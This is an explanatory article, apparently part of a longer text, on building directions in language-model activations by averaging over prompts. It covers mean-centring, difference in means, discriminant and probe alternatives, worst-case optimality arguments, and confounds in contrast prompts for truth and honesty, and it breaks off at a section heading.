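# Directions in a language model's activations defined by averaging over prompts that share a property

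## What a direction in a language model's activations is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. A direction is another list of the same length that researchers associate with some property, such as a statement being true or the model answering honestly. Activations are expected to lie further along the direction when the property is present. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations of many prompts that share the property and subtract a baseline. Researchers use the direction to detect the property in new text or to change what the model writes. The wider field has grown quickly, and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025)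 draws on more than 130 papers about controlling models through their internal representations. It is harder to tell whether a given direction captures the property it is named after, and the answer depends on what one takes a direction to be.

### From a prompt to an activation

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (perhaps five here). A learned table maps each token to a list of numbers called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer (a small network that works on each token separately). Many authors count a whole block as one layer. The attention and MLP layers each take the token's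 list as input and add their output to it. The paper calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers. After the last block, a final matrix turns the list at the last token into a score for every possible next token, and "Paris" should score near the top.

Attention copies information from one token's residual stream into another's. After some layers, the list of numbers at "is" can therefore hold information about the rest of the sentence as well as the word itself, such as that the sentence is about France and should be completed with a capital. In a model that predicts the next token, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token can receive information from all the others. For this reason, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) read the last token by default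 in *Representation Engineering*.

An activation is therefore identified by a layer, a component of the model and a token position. A five-token prompt in a thirty-layer model gives 150 residual-stream activations, each containing hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A direction belongs to one such location. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a direction from one layer can't be used at another just because activations at both layers have the same number of values. Moving it requires an explicit map between the two spaces.

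### Measuring along a direction

A list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point. Let a two-dimensional activation be h = (2, 1) and a direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Their dot product is the sum of the products at each position: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. This is the projection of h on d, and it measures how far h extends along d. The activation (4, −3) is more than twice as long as h, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 because it is perpendicular to d. If d stood for politeness, a projection of zero would mean "neither polite nor rude" only if the origin were neutral, which is not guaranteed.

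Cosine similarity removes the effect of length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. For h and d it is 2.0 / 2.24, or about 0.89. Doubling h to (4, 2) doubles the projection to 4.0 and leaves the cosine where it was. The measure runs from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to −1 for opposite ones. Projections serve to score prompts, while cosines mostly serve to compare two directions, say ones that came from different sets of prompts.

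In a space of thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, two vectors drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this observation weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions in language models. Since a cosine near 0 is expected by chance, only clearly non-zero values need an explanation.

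### Why a concept need not sit in one neuron

In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a model to keep each concept in a single neuron or at a single position in the list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the 57th number in the list is no more likely to be meaningful than any mixture of the numbers.

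Inside the MLP layers, by contrast, a non-linear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual positions a special status. These positions are neurons in the proper sense, but few of them match a concept cleanly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. GPT-4 may have missed some good explanations, but the post adds that every serious attempt to explain neurons in non-toy models has found some that respond to several unrelated things.

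In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost perpendicular to the others. They call this superposition, and they produced it in very small networks. One network had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. It kept only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular, when each was rarely active. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. So when a prompt is scored by projection, a small positive score may come from a neighbouring concept. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. There is pressure towards superposition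 in real networks, though, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all the layers have to communicate through that one stream.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Work with directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues write an activation as the weighted sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present, where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is the degree to which it is present. Only this last step has to be linear, so the model can use an arbitrarily complicated computation to work out from the text that, say, a statement is sarcastic.

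One reason to expect linear structure is that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so later layers can most easily read information when it is stored along directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) also shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that the objective of predicting the next token and the way gradient descent finds solutions together promote linear representations. Lee and colleagues object that this theory covers only the last layer before the output, whereas experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network, a mismatch nobody has yet explained.

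How much the hypothesis claims is also unsettled. Lee and colleagues, following Smith (2024), distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false, because Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and which no single direction can replace. Such counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because it doesn't specify which features are linear directions.

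Lee and colleagues therefore propose replacing the general question with questions about one feature at a time, in a stated model, at a stated layer and on stated data. They discuss an example that shows why the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear classifiers. Classifiers for black against white stones were right 62–75% of the time, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was. A researcher who had tested only for colour would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. The same could happen with "honesty" or "sycophancy", because these human categories may not match the distinctions the model makes.

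### Describing, detecting and steering

A behavioural direction is meant to track something the model does, such as lying or refusing a request, rather than something the text is about. Zou and colleagues make this distinction between functions, such as lying or power-seeking, and concepts, such as truth or utility. For a function, they collect activations at each token of the model's response because, they argue, the model has to engage in the behaviour again with every token it generates.

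People use such directions for description, detection and steering. In description, the direction supports a claim about how the model is organised, for example that it has a common representation of honesty across topics, or that this representation is clearest in the middle layers. For detection, one compares a new activation's projection with a threshold, or trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A linear probe also uses a vector, its weights w, and computes the score w · h + b, where b is a constant. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the example above, adding 2d to h = (2, 1) gives (3.2, 2.6) and raises the projection from 2.0 to 4.0. One can also remove the direction by subtracting from h its projection times d, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.

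A direction that detects a property may not steer it, because a property can be readable from an activation even if no later layer uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation forms from whether the model uses it, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. Zou and colleagues made much the same point in 2023 when they sorted experiments by what each can establish. Predicting the property from activations shows a correlation, while stimulating or suppressing the direction shows a causal effect. Removing the direction and measuring what the model can no longer do tests whether the direction is necessary, and restoring it after completely removing the concept tests whether it is sufficient.

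Yao and colleagues add a mathematical reason for distinguishing detection from steering. A vector added to activations is a displacement, while a probe's weights are a rule for turning activations into scores, and the two change differently when the same activations are written in different units. Suppose that both are (1, 1) and that the first number of every activation is then doubled. The displacement becomes (2, 1), but the probe must become (0.5, 1) to keep its scores the same. It gave 4 for the activation (3, 1), and it still gives 4 for the rewritten activation (6, 1). The cosine between displacement and probe has dropped from 1 to 0.8, though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Yao and colleagues hold that a cosine presupposes a geometry and that authors seldom say which, but they do not conclude that such comparisons are invalid. They find a similar shift in meaning in work by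 Arditi and colleagues on refusal, where the same vector is used at its full length when added to activations but only for its orientation when projected out. Both interventions worked, and both counted as evidence for a single refusal direction.

### From word vectors to whole prompts

The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word vectors that a recurrent network had learned by predicting text. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that apple − apples ≈ car − cars. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", they computed king − man + woman and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result, which was "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time,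 while guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 62% for verbs and 24% for adjectives. Later tests showed that accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of examples. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions of this kind and under 30% on a larger and more varied set.

Three years later, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a difference of this sort to measure gender associations. They projected the names of occupations onto the vector she − he. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist fell toward the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege toward the "he" end. Occupations scored much the same in word vectors from Google News and from a web crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Bolukbasi and colleagues also altered the vectors so that words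 without a gender by definition, such as "nurse", would be equally far from "she" and "he", while "queen" stayed closer to "she". They thus used one direction for both detection and editing, though on a fixed table of word vectors and not inside a running model.

Image researchers developed the idea in parallel. Radford and colleagues (2015) did arithmetic with averaged latent vectors, the lists of numbers from which an image generator makes its pictures. Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions for human concepts in a network's internal space. Zou and colleagues count both as forerunners of their own work. In 2023 several groups, including those that studied truth and honesty, applied the approach to the activations of large language models. Turner and colleagues, for example, took the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts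 and added it to the model's activations as it ran.

A difference vector reflects every way in which its two inputs differ. The word analogies hid this problem, which became apparent when researchers moved from words to prompts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards, so the pair alone does not show which of these the difference vector represents. Truthfulness lacks even a pair of words to start from, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. To isolate one property, a researcher needs many prompts that share it and vary in everything else.

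## How averaging activations yields a direction

Averaging suppresses whatever differs from prompt to prompt. The activation for "Paris is in France" reflects the city, the country and the wording, along with whatever marks the statement as factual. When activations are averaged over several hundred factual statements on unrelated subjects, the contributions of the particular subjects largely cancel, and anything the statements have in common remains. But the statements have more in common than being factual. The average also includes a part shared by all the text a model processes, which is often far larger than the part that reflects the property.

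### What the average converges to

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation of the i-th example as

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

Here f is the vector for the property and αᵢ the strength with which example i shows it. The offset b is the same for all text, and vᵢ contains everything else about the example. The average of n such activations is

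μ = α f + b + (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

where α without an index is the average strength. If the vᵢ are independent of one another and scatter around zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as n grows, by the law of large numbers, and μ tends to αf + b. More prompts reduce the clutter but leave b untouched, so the plain average never becomes a direction for the property alone.

There are two common ways to remove b. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation of general text, which Jorgensen and colleagues take as an estimate of b. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average of prompts that lack the property. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and v̄₊ and v̄₋ the average clutter in each set, then

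δ = μ₊ − μ₋ = (α₊ − α₋) f + (v̄₊ − v̄₋)

The offset b cancels exactly. The second bracket vanishes as long as the clutter has the same average in both sets, even if that average isn't zero. A template that both sets use, or a full stop at the end of every prompt, therefore cancels too. The length of δ depends on how strongly the chosen prompts show the property, which is one reason to care mainly about the direction of δ.

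The number of prompts needed depends on the number of dimensions, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up. Suppose that each of 4,096 coordinates of v varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true difference has length 10. With n prompts in each set, the random error in δ has a typical length of √(2 × 4,096 / n). For 100 prompts that is about 9, nearly as long as the true difference, and the estimate has a cosine of about 0.74 with the true direction. With 1,000 prompts the cosine rises to 0.96. Contrast pairs require fewer prompts, because the two prompts in a pair share most of the variation unrelated to the property. Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one average from the other, but if the unrelated variation has a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the variance of the error is a tenth of what it would be with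 unpaired prompts.

Jorgensen and colleagues average over all token positions of their texts, but tokens from the same text are not independent samples. They resemble one another, so a hundred tokens from one story reduce the error in the average much less than a hundred stories do. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, note that activations from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and they keep each chain together when they divide their data for testing.

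The equation also assumes that all the examples share one f, but averaging gives a direction even when they don't. Mehrafarin and Konstas found such a case. They took activations from the written-out reasoning of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer the same question at once. They then sorted the activations by whether the answer was correct, and built a direction for each question from the averages of the two groups. Rotating the last activation of the prompt onto its question's direction raised Llama's mean accuracy on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. (The sorting requires the correct answers, so the gain doesn't show how well the model could do unaided.) But when they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% again.

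### The offset shared by all text

In most language models, activations are anisotropic, meaning that they cluster on one side of the origin. If they pointed in all directions equally, b would be near zero and the plain average would be enough. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the average cosine similarity between activations of unrelated tokens. For vectors scaled to length 1, the average cosine over many pairs is close to the squared length of their mean, so an average cosine of 0.5 implies a mean about 0.7 long. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) established the pattern for several early models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) cites an explanation by Gao and colleagues (2019), who traced the clustering to rare and unused tokens that push all representations away from the origin in a particular direction.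 Biś and colleagues (2021) described the result as a drift of all representations in the same direction. They also found that subtracting the average left the representations almost perfectly isotropic, according to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023). This would be expected if a single offset b accounted for most of the clustering.

The size of the offset varies between models. Jorgensen and colleagues measured average cosines in the residual stream and found an offset at every layer of four GPT-2 models, though in the two largest it started small and grew over the first few layers. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) also had substantial offsets. The offsets in Llama-2 7B and 13B were much smaller, but not zero. Leaving out the baseline can therefore ruin a direction in one model and damage it less in another.

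### A worked example

Let activations have two coordinates, and let factual prompts average (8, 8) and non-factual ones (8, 6). The cosine between the two averages is

(8 × 8 + 8 × 6) / (11.31 × 10) ≈ 0.99

By this measure the two sets are almost the same, because both averages consist mostly of the offset. Subtracting one average from the other removes the offset and leaves (0, 2), which lies entirely along the second coordinate, where the two sets differ.

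The plain average, (8, 8), would also be a poor detector of factual prompts. Its dot product with the average factual prompt is 128 and with the average non-factual prompt 112, but a non-factual prompt at (12, 6) scores 144 because its first coordinate is large. The dot product with the difference between the averages, (0, 2), doesn't depend on the first coordinate, so that prompt scores 12, the same as the average non-factual prompt and below the factual average of 16.

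Now suppose that the factual prompts are also longer than the others, and that length adds 2 to the first coordinate. The factual average becomes (10, 8) and the difference becomes (2, 2). This vector is 45 degrees away from (0, 2), with equal parts of factuality and length. In the notation above, v̄₊ − v̄₋ is now (2, 0) instead of zero. Using more prompts reduces random error but not this one. If each coordinate of v has a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of each coordinate of the difference is about 1.4 with 16 prompts in each set and 0.14 with 1,600. The extra 2 from length stays the same, so a larger sample makes the estimate converge on (2, 2) instead of (0, 2). Choosing prompts so that the two sets do not differ in length removes this error.

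### Mean-centring and its early results

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to steer a model using only example texts, even for properties with no obvious opposite, such as the fantasy genre. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres, fantasy, science fiction and sports, and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations for each genre. To see what the averages contained, they multiplied each one by the vectors of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and listed the tokens with the highest scores. At layer 29, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average over a sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

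The uncentred averages also carried information about genre, but generic content obscured it. At layer 40, "enchanted" ranked sixth on the uncentred fantasy list, behind five generic adjectives that were also in the top eight on each of the other two lists.

Centring also made the vectors more effective in two experiments. In the first, the researchers averaged activations over examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to GPT-J's activations while it processed a new input without examples. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the plain average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating from English to French, while the other four tasks improved slightly. In the second experiment, GPT-2 Small had to continue toxic comments. A centred vector from affectionate texts reduced toxicity more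 than its uncentred version did.

These results are from 2023 and cover models that were small even then, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The explanation is also incomplete. Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and a layer's anisotropy did not predict whether it would help. If the harm came simply from the size of b, centring should have helped more at the more anisotropic layers.

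### What to subtract

Subtracting an average over general text is not quite the same as subtracting b, since some general text has the property too. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* uses a related baseline for cases without matched counterexamples. As *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes it, one takes the average of the examples with the behaviour and subtracts the average of the full dataset, including those examples. This looks as if it would cancel part of the signal, but it changes only the length. If a share p of the dataset has the property, the overall average is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and so

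μ₊ − μ(all) = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If half the prompts in the worked example are factual, the overall average is (8, 7) and the centred vector is (0, 1), which points in the same direction as before but is half as long.

The identity holds only if the baseline contains the same kind of text as the examples. Web pages differ from short stories by GPT-3.5 in much more than genre. If the web pages' average were (5, 7), centring the factual prompts would give (3, 1), which is about 72 degrees from the second coordinate's axis. There are hints of this problem in the token lists of Jorgensen and colleagues. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, "Celestial" and "Primordial" appear near the top for both fantasy and science fiction after centring, and the words at the opposite end of the science fiction list include "News", "Reuters" and "Opinion". The two genres' shared vocabulary could explain the first observation,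 but the second suggests that the vector partly contrasts fiction with journalism. Contrasting fantasy with science fiction would have removed what all the stories share, but the resulting vector would also depend on science fiction.

Some uses call for subtracting only part of the baseline. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated an activation onto a new direction, they replaced its old orientation entirely, including the offset. They got their best results, 85% accuracy for Llama, by subtracting half of the average of the unsuccessful activations. Accuracy was 80% with no subtraction and 83% when they subtracted three quarters of the average. This is plausible under the model above, because subtracting half of μ₋ from μ₊ leaves (α₊ − α₋/2) f + b/2, which keeps some of the offset that the later layers normally receive. If one instead adds a vector to an activation, the activation already contains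 b, so the vector doesn't need to supply it.

### Directions that separate the classes better

The difference in means is one of several ways to obtain a vector from two labelled sets of activations. The main alternatives optimise different quantities, which explains most of the differences between the resulting vectors. In the table, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each set, which gives how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together.

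| Method | Resulting vector | Quantity that it optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | δ = μ₊ − μ₋ | Distance between the two averages along a direction of length 1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹δ | The same distance relative to the spread within the sets |
| Logistic regression | Weights w that one finds by training | Probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels |
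| Principal component of paired differences | Main axis of the vectors h₊ − h₋ | Variance among the differences |

Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to R. A. Fisher in 1936, takes the difference in means and multiplies it by the inverse covariance. To see the effect, keep δ = (0, 2) and let

Σ = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]

This matrix arises when each coordinate has independent noise with variance 1 and a second feature, unrelated to factuality, adds variance 3 along the diagonal (1, 1). Its inverse is ¼ × [[2.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 2.5]]. Multiplying the inverse by δ = (0, 2) gives (−0.75, 1.25), which is about 31 degrees away from δ.

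The tilt improves classification even though the first coordinate has the same average in both sets. A high first coordinate suggests that the second feature is active and has probably raised the second coordinate too. The negative weight on the first coordinate corrects for this. If both sets follow a normal distribution and the threshold is halfway between their averages, the projection on (0, 2) classifies about 74% of prompts correctly, while the projection on (−0.75, 1.25) classifies about 79% correctly, the most any linear rule can achieve on these data.

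Logistic regression also gives the direction Σ⁻¹δ when the two classes are normally distributed with equal covariance and the data is unlimited, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves. Real experiments rarely come close to unlimited data. A set with fewer prompts than dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly, and logistic regression then converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the few prompts nearest to it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) shows that the first training step from weights near zero goes roughly in the direction of the difference in means, while later steps can move far away from it, particularly with few examples. Stopping early or penalising large weights heavily therefore gives a result close to the difference in means, and a comparison between the two methods is hard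 to interpret without knowing these settings.

Linear discriminant analysis has a more basic problem with small samples, because it requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. Researchers have to alter the matrix first, for example by adding a constant to its diagonal. A larger constant again brings the result closer to δ.

### Why the untilted direction is the better estimate of the feature

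Marks and Tegmark studied true and false statements, and wanted to identify the vector the model uses for truth as well as measure how accurately statements can be classified. They describe a case like the one above, in which a second feature varies independently of truth but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from the second feature, while the line from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones still follows the truth direction. They call a classifier built on this line a mass-mean probe.

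Their method uses both vectors. For new statements from the same dataset, they use the version with Σ⁻¹, since the second feature will vary there as it did before. For statements from another dataset, they drop the correction and project on δ, which can improve accuracy. In the worked example, if the second feature doesn't vary in the new data and only the independent noise is left, projection on (0, 2) classifies 84% correctly. Projection on (−0.75, 1.25) classifies about 80% correctly, because the tilted vector still corrects for interference that is no longer there.

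The case for δ is clearer for steering. Raising the second coordinate by 2 with the tilted vector means adding (−1.2, 2), which also changes the first coordinate by −1.2, a change unrelated to factuality. A classifier's weights can include such a component without harm because the classifier only reads the activation. Adding the same component to the activation pushes the model along another feature. Yao and colleagues insist on this difference between a displacement and a reading rule, and here the covariance matrix turns one into the other.

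Haufe and colleagues (2014) described the same confusion in the analysis of brain recordings. They distinguished a classifier's weights, often called a filter, from the activation pattern, which is how a signal shows up in the data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives their conversion from weights to pattern for a single score, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the example, Σ times (−0.75, 1.25) is (0, 2), so the conversion exactly undoes the tilt. For image networks, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that filters predict well whether a concept is present but model its direction imprecisely, and proposes using patterns instead. Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from averages for the same reason, after checking that the weights of their language-model probes did not point along the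 difference between the classes.

The argument holds only if the second feature varies independently of truth, so that δ is free of it. If the feature is more common among the true statements, δ contains it, and applying the inverse covariance doesn't generally remove it. For the confounded difference (2, 2) from the earlier example, Σ⁻¹ gives (0.5, 0.5), which is still 45 degrees off. Marks and Tegmark also illustrate the tilt with invented data, and geometry alone can't show which vector a model uses. To test this, they intervened in the model, and in most of their conditions the difference in means changed its answers more than the logistic regression direction did.

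### Principal components of paired differences

Some researchers, including Zou and colleagues, take contrast pairs, compute the difference within each pair, and use the first principal component of these differences as the direction. This is the axis along which the differences vary most. Im and Li object that variation is the wrong criterion. In the ideal case, every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean of the differences is then exactly that vector, but the differences don't vary, so their first principal component is undefined.

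Whether this objection applies in practice depends on how the principal component is computed. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean, which here is the shift we want to find. Suppose two differences are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), with mean (0, 2). Subtracting the mean leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose main axis is (1, 0), perpendicular to the shift. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a second variant that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from its two activations. This leaves (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) for the first pair and (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) for the second. The main axis of these four points is (0, 1), the direction of the shift. But the second variant also fails if the differences vary enough. For (3, 2) and (−3, 2), it returns (1, 0) because the variation is larger than the shift, although the mean is still (0, 2). When Im and Li plotted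 real activations for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), the positive and negative examples differed along a line almost perpendicular to the principal component.

A principal component doesn't indicate which way along its axis leads towards the property. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto the vector and reverses it if the positive examples have the lower average. This step uses the class averages, which the difference in means uses from the start.

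*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a study of particle-physics features inside a neural network, points out that the responses of individual pairs can be large and still cancel in the mean. If two pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 2) and (−3, 2), for example, the mean is (0, 2), although neither difference points in that direction. It is therefore worth checking how closely the individual differences agree with their mean before attributing a single direction to the model.

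Nguyen and Leng address a related problem, in which a few very long differences dominate the sum. They scale each difference to length 1 before adding. For example, two differences of (0, 1) and one of (6, 0) add up to (6, 2), which is 72 degrees away from the direction of the first two. After scaling, the sum is (1, 2) and the angle is 27 degrees. Nguyen and Leng derive the direction of this sum as the maximum-likelihood estimate if the scaled differences follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. Scaling weights every pair equally, including pairs whose difference is short because the two prompts hardly differ in the property.

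### In what sense the difference in means is optimal

Im and Li prove that the mean of the differences is the best steering vector by one criterion. Suppose that one adds the same vector v to every negative activation and measures the average squared distance to its positive partner:

average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The v that minimises this is the average of h₊ − h₋, because the mean of any set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them. The theorem requires only that the averages exist, and little in it is specific to language models. Its criterion is closeness in activation space, which a confounded difference such as (2, 2) satisfies perfectly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good result for each prompt, as Im and Li acknowledge.

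Nora Belrose gave a different argument in a post for the research group EleutherAI. It starts from the possibility that the researcher's labels and the model's own concept do not coincide. People may have labelled some false statements as true, for instance, or the model may represent "commonly believed" and not "true". Suppose that one can read the model's concept from an activation x with a linear score

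η(x) = β · x + c

where the researcher doesn't know β. The key assumption is weak. The score η must predict the researcher's labels better than the best constant guess does, however slightly. (The measure of error must also be convex, and it must never penalise a higher score for a positive example or a lower one for a negative example. The usual loss functions for classifiers meet both conditions.)

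It follows that β · δ > 0, where δ is the difference in means for the researcher's labels. Suppose instead that positive examples score no higher on average than negative ones. Replacing each score with its class average can't increase the expected error, because the measure is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this raises the scores of positive examples and lowers those of negative ones, or leaves them unchanged. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as η, which contradicts the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β · δ > 0 beats constant guessing after suitable scaling. So without further assumptions, the researcher can infer from the labels only which half of the space β lies in.

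Adding a vector u of length 1 to the activation changes the model's score by β · u. If u points along δ, the change is positive for every possible β. If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some possible β makes the change negative and arbitrarily large. In the example, δ = (0, 2) and β can be any vector with a positive second coordinate, so adding (0, 1) always raises the score. The tilted vector, scaled to length 1, is (−0.51, 0.86), and for β = (10, 1) it lowers the score by 4.3. The difference in means is thus worst-case optimal, meaning that it maximises the smallest possible change in the model's score.

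The theorem guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size, because β can be arbitrarily short or almost perpendicular to δ. It also assumes that δ comes from the same distribution of prompts on which η beats constant guessing, and that a linear score captures the model's concept. A researcher who knew β would do better to add β itself. The theorem doesn't establish whether a higher score changes what the model writes, which has to be tested empirically. Belrose adds that the theorem covers only editing, and doesn't explain why the difference in means can also be used to read concepts reliably from unfamiliar kinds of data.

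A similar result holds for removing a concept. A theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023), which Marks and Tegmark restate, implies that no linear classifier can beat constant guessing once the two classes have the same average. Removing a two-valued concept by projecting out a single direction therefore requires projecting out δ. In the example, removing the second coordinate moves both averages to (8, 0). Removing the tilted direction leaves them about 1.03 apart, roughly half the original distance, and a new classifier could still use that difference. EleutherAI published an extension of the worst-case argument for adding vectors that covers this kind of erasure.

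These guarantees can hold even when δ contains more than the property. If the model scores factuality along β = (0, 1), adding the confounded vector (2, 2) raises the score by 2, as does adding the clean vector (0, 2). The confounded vector also raises the length coordinate by 2. A researcher who saw the model's answers change as intended could not tell from this alone whether the added vector was clean or confounded.

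## Choosing the prompts that define the direction

A direction represents whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, regardless of what the researcher calls it. Length is only one possible confound. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which describes a way to build contrasts automatically, also lists syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from the text encoder of an image generator. When the prompts for an age direction paired young women with old men, moving along the direction changed the gender of the person in the picture as well as the age.

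Contrast pairs for language models have the same problem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for truthfulness: a request for an accurate summary of an event and a request to make up plausible-sounding details about it. The two requests differ in truthfulness, but also in whether the model has to summarise or invent, and neither involves deceiving anyone.

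A direction can pass its intended test because of a confound. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) used a small Llama model that had to label inferences as entailments or contradictions and never chose "contradiction". They subtracted the average activation of failures from that of successes to find a direction that would repair the reasoning. But on contradictions, successes differed from failures in the label given, "contradiction" rather than "entailment". Steering raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%, but lowered accuracy on entailments from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called many of them contradictions. Using a principal component instead of the difference in means gave a similar result (44.2%), so the problem was in the examples. Among other remedies, they suggest balancing successes and failures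 within each label.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Studies of truth and honesty deal with at least five properties that occur together in most everyday text. For example, people mostly say things that are true, sound plausible, answer the question and match what they believe. To isolate one property, researchers need contrast pairs whose two prompts differ in that property but match in the one most easily confused with it.

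| Property | With the property | Without it | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | Both sound plausible |
| The statement is plausible | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." | "Nairobi is the capital of Australia." | Both are false |
| The model knows the subject | "What does the protein haemoglobin do?" | "What does the protein catalophorin do?" (an invented name) | The question |
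| The answer is correct | In a novel, Australia's capital is Perth. What is it in the novel? "Perth." | The same question. "Darwin." | Neither is the real capital |
| The speaker is honest | Ann thinks the capital is Sydney and says, "It's Sydney." | Ann thinks the capital is Canberra and says, "It's Sydney." | The statement, which is false |

The last distinction matters most for detecting lies. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true, so an honest model can be wrong. A prompt can specify what a character believes, as in the pair about Ann, but not what the model itself believes. A researcher has to infer the model's beliefs from how it answers when it has no reason to lie.

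### Four ways to collect activations

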